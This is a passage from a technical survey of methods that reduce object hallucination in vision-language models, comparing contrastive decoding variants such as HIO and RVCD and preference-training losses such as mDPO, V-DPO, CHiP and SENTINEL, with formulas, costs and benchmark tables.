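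Hallucination-Induced Optimization (HIO), the method that Lyu and colleagues propose, uses preference training to build the contrast branch itself. They begin by asking when the subtraction works. Let c be the correct word and h an invented one, with logits z in the original model and z′ in the contrast branch. The correct word wins if

z′(h) − z′(c) > [(1 + α) / α] × [z(h) − z(c)]

At α = 1, contrastive decoding corrects the error only if the invented word's lead in the contrast branch is more than twice its original lead. In the earlier plate example, "knife" led "fork" by 0.3, so its lead in the contrast branch had to exceed 0.6. With the noisy picture, that lead was 1.3 in the case where VCD worked and −0.7 in the case where it failed.

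Every invented candidate word has to meet this condition, or the subtraction may replace one hallucination with another. Lyu and colleagues instead add up the margins for all the invented words. They acknowledge that their condition on the sum is necessary but not sufficient, since a large margin for one word can offset a margin that is too small for another.

To widen the margins, one method trains a copy of the model to prefer mistakes. The training data come from the human corrections in *RLHF-V*. At each correction, the original model generates its most probable next tokens and completes the sentence from each one. This gives several likely errors per correction instead of only the one an annotator marked.

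The loss is DPO with the roles reversed, plus a term that acts directly on the logits:

loss = −Σ { log σ( β × [change(invented) − change(corrected)] ) + κ × [z′(invented) − z′(correct)] }

The sum runs over the invented versions. In the second term, z′(invented) is the average logit of an invented version's tokens, z′(correct) is the logit of the correct token, and κ is a weight. Lyu and colleagues added this term because the margin sometimes fell below zero when they trained with the preference loss alone.

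Some of the model's proposals will be right. If it suggests "glass" and there is a glass on the table, the second model learns to favour "glass", and the subtraction then penalises a real object. Lyu and colleagues accept this risk and rely on the human corrections to limit it.

When the system answers a question, both models receive the same clean picture and the same text, and the second model's logits are subtracted with α = 1 and the usual plausibility constraint. The result is close to ordinary preference training. Training with DPO gives the second model an implied reward, which here favours hallucination. Leaving aside the extra term and the constraint, subtracting the second model at α = 1 gives each token a weight of

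p_ref(w) × exp(−hallucination reward(w) / β)

This has the same form as the best model in the DPO derivation, with the sign of the reward reversed and the formula applied one token at a time. Unlike DPO, HIO leaves the original model unchanged and lets the user adjust α after training.

Lyu and colleagues compared HIO with direct sampling on POPE and MME. On POPE's adversarial COCO questions, HIO raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 79.0% to 84.3%, while VCD raised it to 80.9%. HIO made the model recognise more of the objects present and, unlike VCD, barely changed the rate of false "yes" answers (about 15% to 16%). But *Pensieve* had measured 83.6% for greedy decoding on the same version of the benchmark, so HIO's advantage over greedy decoding may be less than a percentage point.

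The caption results are stronger, although the paper doesn't name the baseline's decoding rule. The share of descriptions with an invented object fell from 50.0% to 41.4%, and the share of mentioned objects that were invented fell from 15.4% to 10.5%. Coverage stayed at about 77% and the descriptions became slightly longer, so the improvement didn't come from shorter or less complete descriptions.

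In a separate test with a lower starting point, Lyu and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time. The reversed preference loss alone cut the share of captions with an invented object from 33.4% to 18.6%. Using several errors per correction lowered it to 14.2%, and adding the logit term lowered it to 11.2%.

HIO wasn't always better than VCD. With MiniGPT-4 on the adversarial A-OKVQA questions, it scored 58.4%, below both VCD (60.7%) and sampling (58.9%). Lyu and colleagues compare HIO only with other decoding methods. Testing it against ordinary DPO on the same corrections would show whether a second model is worth having.

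### Targeting particular objects

Lee and Song's method, RVCD (May 2025), chooses what to subtract from a list of suspected errors. The model first writes a draft with greedy decoding. An object detector, YOLOv8x, then searches the picture for the objects in the draft. For each one, RVCD retrieves an AI-generated picture of that object alone on a white background, and the model runs on these pictures too. The score is

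s = z + α × Σ (z − z_undetected) + β × Σ (z_detected − z)

with α = 1 and β = 0.1 (unrelated to DPO's β). The last term protects real objects. Shown a picture of a single fork, LLaVA-1.5 also considers "knife", "spoon" and "table", so subtracting the fork's scores could remove a real knife from the description.

RVCD reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions with an invented object from 22.1% to 11.3% compared with greedy decoding, and the share of mentioned objects that were invented from 7.1% to 3.9%. The share of captions with an invented object was 8.4% when RVCD used COCO's own labels instead of the detector and had no protective term. RVCD's picture collection covers the words on CHAIR's list, so the method suits this test unusually well, but it does not help with invented objects outside that list.

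The reported increase in POPE accuracy, from 72.2% to 88.5%, is less convincing because other researchers measured much higher scores for LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding. The same results table also lists identical figures for HALC and DoLa on LLaVA-1.5, including the standard deviations, so it is weak evidence of how HALC handles yes/no questions.

In *Mask What Matters*, Chen, Liu and Qiu (2026) return to using a single altered image. They use DINO, a vision network trained without labels, to find the most prominent parts of the image, and cover 80% of the image with its average colour. This should remove the evidence for real objects more thoroughly than noise does. The table shows percentage accuracy on POPE.

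| Model and version | Regular decoding | VCD | Object-aligned masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, random | 84.7 | 87.6 | 89.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5, popular | 80.8 | 83.0 | 85.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5, adversarial | 77.4 | 79.4 | 81.9 |
| Qwen-VL, random | 86.1 | 86.7 | 88.0 |
| Qwen-VL, popular | 83.6 | 84.0 | 85.5 |
| Qwen-VL, adversarial | 81.1 | 81.6 | 82.9 |

Regular decoding here means sampling, so the comparison has the same weakness as VCD's. Masking 20% of the picture instead of 80% changed LLaVA-1.5's F1 on COCO by only half a point or less. Either the most prominent fifth of a picture holds most of the information useful for the contrast, or the exact content of the altered picture isn't very important.

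### The cost of each contrast

The table lists the methods by what their contrast branch lacks or changes. A pass is one run of the language model for one token. Lee and Song measured the times, which are relative to greedy decoding (0.034 seconds per token).

| Method | Contrast branch | Passes per token | Time | Outside model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCD | Noisy picture | 2 | 2.2× | None |
| M3ID | No picture | 2 | – | None |
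| ICD | Misleading instruction | 2 | – | None |
| SID | Least attended image tokens | 2, one shortened | – | None |
| AvisC | Over-attended image tokens | 2 | – | None |
| HALC | Other crops of the picture | 1, plus 4 for about a third of words | 23.8× | Detector and BLIP |
| DoLa | Earlier layer | 1 | 1.4× | None |
| HIO | Model trained to hallucinate | 2 | – | None after training |
| RVCD | Pictures of single objects | 1, plus 1 per object in the draft | 6.1× | Detector |
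| Object-aligned masking | Prominent regions covered | 2 | – | DINO, once per picture |

The methods also differ in memory use. Each run stores intermediate results for the tokens it has processed, about half a megabyte per token for a model of LLaVA-1.5's size at 16-bit precision. A second run with the full image and a 100-token description therefore needs roughly a third of a gigabyte more. M3ID's second run needs less because it has no image tokens. Favero and colleagues suggest processing both runs together as a batch, which saves time but uses more memory.

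HIO uses the most memory if the second model has its own complete set of weights, which would take about 14 gigabytes for 7 billion parameters. Training took two to four hours, using four RTX 3090 GPUs for LLaVA-1.5.

Chen and colleagues estimated that HALC would take 2.4 times as long as greedy decoding, or 1.35 times if the crops ran in parallel. They counted four extra passes for 35% of the words and treated the detector's time as negligible. But Lee and Song measured 0.8 seconds per token, or 80 seconds for a 100-token description that greedy decoding finishes in less than four.

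## 2024 to 2026: losses that make the preference depend on the image

Preference training avoids a second pass at inference, but ordinary DPO never compares what a model writes when it has the image with what it writes when it doesn't. In *MDPO* (June 2024), Wang, Zhou and colleagues tested how much the images contribute to DPO by removing them.

### Training with the pictures removed

One experiment used DPO to train Bunny, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 preference pairs from Silkie, a collection of answers by 12 vision-language models. The first run used standard DPO. The second removed every image from the training data, so the model saw only the question and the two answers. On MMHal-Bench, the model trained without images scored about the same as the other, or slightly better.

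However, ordinary DPO had hardly helped Bunny. It raised the model's score from 2.11 to 2.28 out of 6 and lowered its hallucination rate from 58% to 56%, a difference of about two questions. On Object HalBench, the share of responses with an invented object rose from 43.0% to 44.3%. The experiment therefore shows that DPO can produce a small gain without the images, but not whether images matter when DPO works well.

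The loss itself allows this to happen. A response's log-probability splits into two parts:

log p(y | image, question) = log p(y | question) + gain(y)

where gain(y) is the amount the image adds, the same quantity that M3ID uses in decoding. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' totals. Suppose a pair for the sink photograph prefers "sponge" to "knife". Training can widen the gap by improving the model's reading of the worktop, or by making "knife" less likely beside any sink. If the gap grows by 5 either way, the loss is identical, but the model that has merely become wary of knives will also miss real ones. With answers from 12 different models, length and phrasing may give the better answer away too.

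In *V-DPO*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2024) measured how much of DPO's effect on LLaVA-1.5 depended on the image. They compared the log-probabilities of accurate and hallucinated responses before and after DPO, once with the image and once with zeros in its place. DPO widened the gap between the two kinds of response by 18.54 with the image and by 7.58 without it. The gap therefore widened about 40% as much without the image, so DPO did use the images here, though far from exclusively.

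### mDPO's image term and anchor

Wang and colleagues kept the DPO loss and added two terms to it. One prefers the same response under the full picture to that response under a random crop covering less than 20% of it:

image loss = −log σ( β × [change(y⁺, full picture) − change(y⁺, crop)] )

As before, "change" is the log-probability a response has gained or lost relative to the reference model. If the model learns something from the text alone, both changes move by the same amount and this loss stays at its starting value of 0.693. The loss falls only if training makes the response depend more on the missing part of the image.

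The other term is an anchor for the preferred response:

anchor loss = −log σ( β × change(y⁺, full picture) − δ )

with δ set to 0. It deals with the problem described earlier, that DPO can succeed while the preferred response becomes less probable. In the earlier example, DPO treated a fall of 1 in that response's log-probability and a rise of 5 as equally good. With β = 0.1, the anchor adds 0.744 for the fall and 0.474 for the rise, so the two outcomes no longer tie. It is a push and not a guarantee, because a large enough gain elsewhere in the loss can still outweigh it.

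The table gives the results for Bunny and LLaVA-1.5. All columns except the MMHal-Bench score are percentages. Wang and colleagues tested the separate terms on two of the three benchmarks.

| Model and training | MMHal-Bench score | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate | Object HalBench, responses with an invention | AMBER CHAIR | AMBER Cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny | 2.11 | 58 | 43.0 | 9.8 | 75.6 |
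| DPO | 2.28 | 56 | 44.3 | 7.9 | 74.1 |
| DPO and anchor | 2.36 | 53 | 40.3 | – | – |
| DPO and image term | 2.50 | 48 | 34.3 | – | – |
| mDPO (both) | 2.96 | 42 | 27.0 | 4.9 | 67.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 2.19 | 57 | 54.7 | 7.4 | 51.8 |
| DPO | 2.14 | 65 | 49.0 | 6.5 | 55.1 |
| mDPO | 2.39 | 54 | 35.7 | 4.4 | 52.4 |

The image term improved results more than the anchor did, and combining them improved results by more than the sum of their separate effects. This is likely because the image term also depends only on a difference, here between the response's probability given the whole image and given the crop. Training can widen that difference by making the response improbable given the crop, which doesn't help when the model is shown whole images. The anchor raises the response's probability given the whole image.

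About half of mDPO's advantage over DPO on MMHal-Bench comes from the 12 questions that assume something false about the picture. Bunny averaged 1.50 on these with DPO and 4.17 with mDPO. On questions about attributes, Bunny scored 3.08 with mDPO, below the 3.92 it scored before any preference training. Its coverage on AMBER also fell by eight points, which Wang and colleagues call minor. LLaVA-1.5 kept its coverage, so mDPO doesn't always cause this loss.

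The image term is a training counterpart of contrastive decoding. Written out, the quantity in its brackets is

[log p(y⁺ | full picture) − log p(y⁺ | crop)] − [the same difference in the reference model]

VCD compares each candidate word's score with the original image and with a distorted one, and adds the difference to the word's score as the model writes. mDPO instead trains the model to make a similar difference larger for whole responses. mDPO has an advantage because its image term applies only to responses that a judge has already marked as better, whereas VCD can favour an invented word that a misleading patch of the image supports.

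### Visual guidance in V-DPO

In November 2024, Xie and colleagues built the comparison into the objective from which DPO is derived. They added a reward for answering differently with the image than without it:

average r(x, y) − β × KL(p ‖ p_ref) + η × KL(p with image ‖ p without image)

The same steps that lead to DPO then give the loss for one pair:

loss = −log σ( β × [change(y⁺) − change(y⁻)] − η × [gain(y⁺) − gain(y⁻)] )

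The minus sign before η means that when the image supports the preferred response more than the rejected one, the model has to widen the gap between them further to reach the same loss. Training treats the gains as constants during each update, so they affect only the size of each pair's gradient. At the start of ordinary DPO, the factor that scales this gradient is 0.5. With η at 0.1, the setting for human-labelled pairs, a difference of 10 between the gains raises it to 0.73.

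If the image supports the rejected response by the same margin, the factor drops to 0.27. In these pairs, the model has misread the image, for instance by mistaking a shiny edge for a knife. V-DPO corrects these errors less strongly than ordinary DPO does, so it shares a weakness with contrastive decoding that mDPO's image term avoids.

Xie and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on two sets of 5,000 preference pairs. One set consisted of human corrections from RLHF-V. The other was synthetic and included pairs of images as well as pairs of responses. In one example, an image generator replaced the cake a couple was cutting with a pile of rocks, and the model had to prefer the answer "a pile of rocks" only for the altered image.

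| Pairs and loss | AMBER CHAIR | AMBER Cover | AMBER F1 | POPE F1 | MMHal-Bench hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7.8 | 51.0 | 74.7 | 86.0 | 62 |
| Synthetic, DPO | 7.3 | 50.2 | 83.1 | 86.4 | 59 |
| Synthetic, V-DPO | 6.6 | 49.1 | 83.5 | 86.9 | 53 |
| RLHF-V, DPO | 5.7 | 49.7 | 80.9 | 87.1 | 60 |
| RLHF-V, V-DPO | 5.6 | 49.7 | 81.6 | 87.2 | 56 |

Most of the improvement comes from the pairs and ordinary DPO. Visual guidance adds less than a point on most measures, and with training on the human corrections it leaves the AMBER descriptions almost unchanged. Its clearest effect is on MMHal-Bench with the synthetic pairs, a drop from 59% to 53%, or about six questions.

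The measurements with and without the image are also ambiguous. After V-DPO, the gap between accurate and hallucinated responses widened by 19.17 with the image and 6.35 without it, which seems to show less reliance on text than after DPO. But Xie and colleagues also plotted the image's own contribution to the gap, which grew by nearly the same amount with V-DPO (11.10) as with DPO (11.25). Subtracting the first two V-DPO figures gives 12.82 rather than 11.10, so the figures are probably not simple averages. V-DPO was clearly ahead only for pairs of images, with a shift of 11.01 against 9.37 for DPO.

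The run without an image normally uses the model being trained, whose language prior shifts during training. A variant that used the original model for that run lowered CHAIR further, to 6.3% on the synthetic pairs and 5.2% on the human corrections, and raised F1 on both.

### CHiP and the choice of rejected picture

Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (January 2025), in *CHiP*, combined an image term like mDPO's with finer comparisons of the text:

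loss = image loss + response loss + λ × segment loss + 0.1 × token loss

The response loss is ordinary DPO, and the segment loss gives extra weight to the corrected words, much as in RLHF-V. The token loss compares the whole distribution over next words at each position:

token loss = β × D(y⁺) − β × D(y⁻)

where D(y) adds up, position by position, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the reference model's predictions and those of the model in training. Training treats D(y⁺) as a constant. As printed, then, the term rewards the model for moving away from the reference model's predictions along the rejected response.

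The team trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6 and the version of Muffin fine-tuned on VQAv2 on about 5,000 RLHF-V pairs. For LLaVA-1.6, the share of Object HalBench responses with an invented object fell from 14.1% to 11.0% with DPO and to 4.9% with CHiP. For Muffin, it fell from 21.5% to 13.1% with DPO and to 6.2% with CHiP. On AMBER, CHiP cut the share of LLaVA-1.6's descriptions with an invented object from 48.6% to 24.5%, but coverage also fell, from 61.0% to 57.8%. DPO left coverage unchanged.

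The tests of separate terms make the image term look less decisive than in mDPO. They use LLaVA-1.6 and 300 Object HalBench responses.

| Terms in the loss | Responses with an invention (%) |
|---|---|
| Response (ordinary DPO) | 11.0 |
| Response and image | 9.8 |
| Response, segment and token | 9.2 |
| Response, image and token | 8.6 |
| Response, image and segment | 6.1 |
| All four (CHiP) | 4.9 |

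Adding the image term to DPO fixed only about four responses. Hallucination fell much more when the loss also singled out the corrected words. This makes sense if the image term trains the model to rely on the image but doesn't identify which of the 60 or so words in a response should depend on it.

The rejected picture has to resemble the original. Fu and colleagues got their best result, 4.9%, by adding noise in 500 steps, the kind of noise VCD uses. A random crop gave 5.8% and a rotated picture 7.8%. An all-black picture gave 9.4% and an unrelated one 10.9%, no better than the 9.2% without an image term. mDPO shows the same pattern on Object HalBench. Bunny hallucinated objects in 27.0% of responses when trained with crops, 40.7% with unrelated pictures and 40.3% without the image term. On MMHal-Bench, however, even unrelated pictures raised its score. A model can presumably learn that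 a description of a kitchen doesn't fit a black picture without learning to recognize individual objects, such as knives.

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Entity-Centric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, took the resemblance further by using an image generator to delete or replace about 30% of the objects in each picture. They also added a term for the question:

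question loss = −log σ( β × [change(y, original question) − change(y, altered question)] )

Wu and colleagues report in their abstract an 85.9% reduction in hallucination on Object HalBench. If the baseline is LLaVA-1.5's rate of 52.3%, this would leave about 7.4%. But RLAIF-V, an earlier project whose preference data they reused, had already brought the same model down to 8.5%, so the new terms probably account for only a small part of the drop.

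### A comparison that no longer follows from the theory

The image term looks like DPO, but it isn't what the DPO derivation yields. There, the incomputable quantity β log Z cancels because both responses have the same input. With two different pictures, it doesn't. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, point out that a remainder is left over,

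β log [ Z(full picture, question) / Z(crop, question) ]

and that mDPO and similar methods simply omit it. The omission shifts the target gap by an unknown amount that varies from one pair of pictures to the next.

Their alternative, SymMPO, uses two similar pictures, m and m′, with a correct response to each, y and y′. Each response serves as the rejected one for the other picture:

loss = −log σ( β × [change(y, m) − change(y′, m)] ) − log σ( β × [change(y′, m′) − change(y, m′)] )

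The picture is the same within each half of the loss, so the incomputable quantity cancels. The loss also closes the loophole that Wang and colleagues found. If training teaches the model to favour y over y′ by an amount t whatever the picture shows, that preference is right for one picture and wrong for the other. The loss then becomes −log σ(βt) − log σ(−βt), which is lowest at t = 0, where training began. SymMPO's full loss also includes ordinary DPO, an anchor, and a penalty for unequal gaps in the two halves.

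In *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) tried to find out whether the missing quantity matters in practice. Models trained on comparisons between pictures scored 1.97 points lower than models trained on comparisons between responses with one dataset, and 0.56 points lower with another. This test changes what the model learns to compare as well as the mathematics, so the missing quantity may not explain the whole difference. In a closer test, they kept both pictures in the input throughout and varied only the instruction about which one to use. The mismatch still lowered the score, but by less.

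Deng and colleagues also compared the main losses on the same data, so theirs is the fairest comparison of the group. They trained each of two newer 7-billion-parameter models on pairs with synthetic rejected pictures and on pairs with carefully edited ones. S-VCO applies the image term in both directions. IC-VCO, their own method, puts both pictures into one input and tells the model which to describe, so the quantity that can't be computed cancels. The scores are percentages averaged over five benchmarks.

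| Loss | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, synthetic | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, edited | LLaVA-OneVision, synthetic | LLaVA-OneVision, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 59.1 | 59.1 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| DPO | 60.3 | 60.4 | 65.0 | 66.1 |
| V-DPO | 60.2 | 60.4 | 65.1 | 66.3 |
| S-VCO | 60.8 | 61.4 | 66.0 | 66.3 |
| mDPO | 61.6 | 62.0 | 65.7 | 66.2 |
| SymMPO | 61.5 | 62.1 | 65.9 | 66.1 |
| IC-VCO | 62.8 | 63.4 | 66.3 | 66.8 |

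The differences are small. V-DPO scores about the same as DPO throughout. SymMPO and mDPO never differ by more than 0.2 points, so SymMPO's correction to the theory brought no visible benefit by itself. However, Deng and colleagues left out one of SymMPO's terms to keep the labelling costs equal. On LLaVA-OneVision with edited pictures, the scores for all the losses from DPO to SymMPO are within 0.3 points of each other.

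The anchor may explain more of the gains than the image terms do. Removing it from IC-VCO lowered the score on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave from 63.4 to 61.2, a larger drop than from removing any other part. mDPO and SymMPO also have anchors, while V-DPO has none. In mDPO's own tests on Bunny, however, the image term mattered more than the anchor. The benchmarks also differ. Deng and colleagues used only AMBER's yes/no questions, so their averages don't measure how often the models invent objects in free descriptions.

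### C²-DPO and contextual preference gain

In August 2026, Ko and colleagues proposed a general measure of whether a preference depends on the input. Let x be the full input and x′ the same input with something useful removed. The contextual preference gain is

CPG = β × [change(y⁺, x) − change(y⁻, x)] − β × [change(y⁺, x′) − change(y⁻, x′)]

It is positive if training has strengthened the preference more with the extra information than without it.

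In their main test, Ko and colleagues supplied a correct caption as the extra information, alongside the picture and the question. They trained the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL with DPO and two variants: SimPO, which needs no reference model, and RDPO, which adjusts for length. On 2,000 of the training examples, removing the caption hardly changed the preference for any of the three methods, so the gains from including it clustered around zero. Ko and colleagues call this context blindness. Across several models, a higher gain went with less hallucination on Object HalBench and AMBER.

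Their method, C²-DPO, trains on the gain directly:

loss = DPO loss(x) + λ₁ × [−log σ(CPG)] + λ₂ × DPO loss(x′)

The middle term rewards the model for having a stronger preference with the caption than without it. The model could satisfy this term just by weakening its preference when the caption is missing, so the last term requires it to keep choosing correctly in that case. Both weights lie between 0.3 and 0.5.

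The headline result is a 36% relative fall in the share of Qwen2-VL's Object HalBench responses with an invented object. The starting point for that figure is not the base model but DPO with captions:

| Training | Qwen2-VL, Object HalBench | Qwen2-VL, AMBER Hal | LLaVA-1.5, Object HalBench | LLaVA-1.5, AMBER Hal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1 | 35.5 | 52.7 | 35.5 |
| DPO without captions | 6.0 | 39.9 | 27.4 | 25.5 |
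| DPO with captions | 2.5 | 17.5 | 5.9 | 14.9 |
| C²-DPO | 1.6 | 16.1 | 4.8 | 13.8 |

A drop from 2.5% to 1.6% is about three responses if the test had the usual 300. The calibration also worked only with all its terms together. With the middle term but not the last one, Qwen2-VL's rate rose to 3.5%, and LLaVA-1.5's stayed at 5.9%. Ko and colleagues don't report AMBER's Cover score, so the rates may have fallen because the models named fewer objects.

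The table also doesn't fit well with the idea of blindness. Adding captions to the training input cut LLaVA-1.5's rate from 27.4% to 5.9%, a far bigger improvement than C²-DPO added afterwards. Yet the team measured a gain near or below zero throughout training for DPO with captions, so captions can evidently help a great deal without raising the gain.

A model that uses the caption well can also have a gain of zero. Ko and colleagues state in an appendix that the measure is relative to the reference model, so if the caption widened the gap between the two responses by 8 before training and still widens it by 8 afterwards, the gain is zero. The test shows that DPO didn't teach the models to use captions more than they already did.

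It also doesn't show that the model ignores the image, because the picture stays in the input both times. A correct caption mostly repeats what the picture shows, so a model that processes the image well should gain little from the caption. Xie and colleagues tested dependence on the image more directly by blanking out the picture. The gap widened by about 11 more with the picture than without it, a contextual preference gain of about 1.1 at β = 0.1. They used a different model and different data, but their result is hard to reconcile with a preference that ignores the image.

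Ko and colleagues tried removing the image or adding noise to it when they trained C²-DPO, and also tried removing the caption or replacing it with a random one. On Object HalBench, all four versions had a hallucination rate of 1.6% or 1.7%. On AMBER, the version trained without the image hallucinated in 18.2% of descriptions and the version trained with a noisy image in 18.1%, both slightly worse than the 17.5% from DPO with captions. Only the two caption versions improved on DPO, at 17.1% and 16.1%. The team suggests that removing the image takes away the evidence the responses should rest on, while removing the caption leaves the image as a stable reference.

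## 2024 to 2026: penalising single phrases and training on the model's own errors

An image term in the loss can make a preference depend on the picture, but it doesn't identify which words were wrong. In CHiP's tests, hallucination fell most when the loss also singled out the corrected words. Other groups focused on the preference pairs. They narrowed the penalty to a phrase or sentence, had the model write both responses, or gave some pairs more weight.

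### One altered phrase at a time

In *Mitigating Object Hallucination in MLLMs via Data-Augmented Phrase-Level Alignment*, Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025) trained a model, HALVA, by penalising only the phrases that differ between a correct description and an altered one. In one of their examples, "A young man in a white shirt" becomes "A young woman in a black dress", and only the pairs "man" and "woman", and "white shirt" and "black dress", count towards the penalty.

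The images came from Visual Genome. Google's Gemini wrote a correct description of each image from human annotations of its regions, then rewrote it with different objects, attributes, actions or places. For about 9,000 pairs, the replacements came from a list of things that often appear together. For another 11,000, Gemini chose similar replacements itself. The last 1,500 pairs were yes/no questions with the answer reversed. Detailed descriptions average 71 words, with about 11 altered phrases each.

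The loss compares each correct phrase with its altered counterpart:

phrase loss = average of −log { p(correct phrase) / [p(correct phrase) + p(altered phrase)] }

A phrase's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, given the picture, the question and the text before it in its own version of the description. If the model gives "man" 90% and "woman" 5%, but "white shirt" only 10% and "black dress" 20%, the losses are 0.05 and 1.10. The training push on each pair is equal to the altered phrase's share of the pair's total probability, which is 5% for the person and 67% for the clothes. The push is therefore about 13 times as strong for the clothes, where the model favours the wrong phrase.

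Ordinary DPO would apply one factor to the whole pair, even to the parts the model already gets right. The opening words "A young" cancel, but the words "in a" don't, because they follow "man" in one sentence and "woman" in the other. DPO would make "in a" more likely after "man" and less likely after "woman", a change that has nothing to do with the picture. RLHF-V's extra weight on corrected segments reduces the influence of such words, and HALVA's loss removes it.

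A second term keeps the rest of the model's behaviour in place:

loss = phrase loss + α × Σ KL(p_ref ‖ p)

The sum runs over the tokens of correct answers from the base model's training data, and α is 0.4 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5. When α was 0.01, the model kept repeating "a white house with a pink house" in its description of a painting.

The table gives the results on AMBER, in percent.

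| Model | CHAIR | Cover | Hal | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (7B) | 7.8 | 51.0 | 36.4 | 74.7 |
| HA-DPO (7B) | 6.7 | 49.8 | 30.9 | 78.1 |
| HALVA (7B) | 6.6 | 53.0 | 32.2 | 83.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 6.6 | 51.9 | 30.5 | 73.1 |
| HALVA (13B) | 6.4 | 52.6 | 30.4 | 86.5 |

HALVA's descriptions improved only a little, and the larger model's hardly at all. But both models named slightly more of the real objects, which is unusual for preference training.

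The large gains in F1 are harder to interpret. For the 7-billion version, F1 rose from 83.3% to 93.3% on AMBER's existence questions, where the right answer is always "no". On POPE, where F1 favours "yes", HALVA's score fell from 85.9% to 84.8%. A model that had simply become more likely to say "no" would show the same pattern. Sarkar and colleagues did reach 87.1% on POPE, but with α at 0.005, far below the setting for their other results and below even the one that produced the repeated houses.

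Effects on other kinds of hallucination were mixed. F1 on AMBER's attribute questions rose from 64.6% to 77.1%, while F1 on relations fell from 65.6% to 63.1%. On HallusionBench, a test built around visual illusions, charts and edited pictures, accuracy rose from 47.1% to 49.0%, but the gain was not statistically significant by the team's own test. Accuracy on general tests barely changed, staying at 78.5% on VQAv2 and going from 58.3% to 58.2% on TextVQA, which requires reading text in pictures. HA-DPO lost 0.9 and 1.6 points on these two tests.

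The best evidence for the phrase loss comes from an experiment that kept HALVA's pairs but changed the training method. Sarkar and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on the pairs with HA-DPO's code, which trains on whole responses. In the resulting model's captions, 14.6% of the objects were hallucinated, compared with 15.4% for the base model and 11.7% for HALVA. Whole-response training therefore reduced hallucination much less than the phrase loss did with the same pairs.

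### Stopping at the first wrong sentence

Invented objects tend to appear late in a description and can lead the model to invent more. In *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested how strong this second effect is by removing the invented objects from the second sentence of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions and letting the model continue. The later sentences then contained fewer invented objects and more real ones.

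Their training method, SENTINEL, builds its pairs one sentence at a time:

1. The model writes several candidates for the next sentence.
2. A parser extracts the objects each candidate mentions, and two object detectors, Grounding DINO and YOLO-World, look for them in the picture.
3. A sentence with an object that both detectors fail to find becomes the rejected response. A sentence whose objects both detectors find becomes the preferred one. The procedure ignores objects on which the detectors disagree.
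4. The correct sentence joins the text so far, and the model writes candidates for the next one.

The loss applies DPO to that one sentence and treats the earlier sentences as part of the input. Suppose the description has correctly covered the sink and the tap, and the candidates for the next sentence are one about a sponge and one about a knife. Training compares only those two sentences.

After training on 8,600 such pairs, the share of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions that mentioned an invented object fell from 35.5% to 14.6% on AMBER and from 52.7% to 4.3% on Object HalBench. VQAv2 and TextVQA scores barely changed. Peng and colleagues don't report Cover scores with these results, so the model may also be mentioning fewer of the objects that are in the image.

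The clean context explains less of the improvement than the method's name suggests. With the model's ordinary greedy text as the context instead, the hallucination rate on Object HalBench rose from 4.3% to 8.6%, and with a hallucinated sentence it rose to 14.3%. On AMBER the corresponding rates were 14.6%, 15.6% and 18.6%. Even the worst version was far better than the base model, so most of the improvement must come from comparing single sentences that the model wrote itself.

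### Letting the model write both responses

SENTINEL uses outside models only to judge text, not to write it. RLAIF-V (2024) had already done this with whole responses. The model being trained describes a picture several times, and a language model splits each description into separate claims. An open vision-language model checks the claims against the picture, and the description with fewer rejected claims becomes the preferred one. Checking a single claim, such as whether there is a sponge by the sink, is easier than grading a whole paragraph, so the judge doesn't have to be a system like GPT-4V.

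In Peng and colleagues' comparison, RLAIF-V lowered LLaVA-1.5's hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 52.7% to 7.8%. But it also lowered accuracy on VQAv2 from 78.5% to 75.2% and on HallusionBench's questions from 46.9% to 35.4%.

CSR (2024), short for calibrated self-rewarding, scores the model's descriptions without a judge that reads claims. The model generates several candidate sentences at each step, and each sentence gets a score that combines the model's own probability for it with its similarity to the picture according to CLIP. The descriptions with the highest and lowest total scores form a preference pair for training, and the process repeats with the newly trained model. Using the model's probability alone would reward whatever it was already likely to generate, including hallucinated objects such as the knife beside the sink.

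Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations*, list caption hallucination rates of 51.0% for LLaVA-1.5, 28.0% for CSR and 20.8% for RLAIF-V. On POPE, however, RLAIF-V lowered F1 from 85.9% to 78.9%, while CSR raised it to 87.0%.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues, 2025) presents CHAIR-DPO, which uses an object detector as a simpler judge. The model answers each prompt twice, and the detector lists the objects in the picture. The answer with the smaller share of invented objects (the lower CHAIR score) becomes the preferred one. The researchers dropped ties, which removed nearly 90% of the data and left 70,000 pairs for LLaVA-1.5.

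The strength of DPO's tie to the reference model, β, sets how far the model moves:

| Training | AMBER CHAIR | AMBER Hal | AMBER Cover | Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (LLaVA-1.5) | 7.6 | 35.0 | 51.7 | 47.4 |
| CHAIR-DPO, β = 0.5 | 3.8 | 18.4 | 48.7 | 20.1 |
| CHAIR-DPO, β = 0.3 | 3.2 | 16.2 | 47.4 | 13.1 |
| CHAIR-DPO, β = 0.2 | 3.0 | 14.7 | 46.6 | 8.6 |

Each step that reduced invented objects also reduced coverage somewhat. The scoring rule makes this likely, because an answer that names one real object scores higher than an answer that names five real objects and an invented one.

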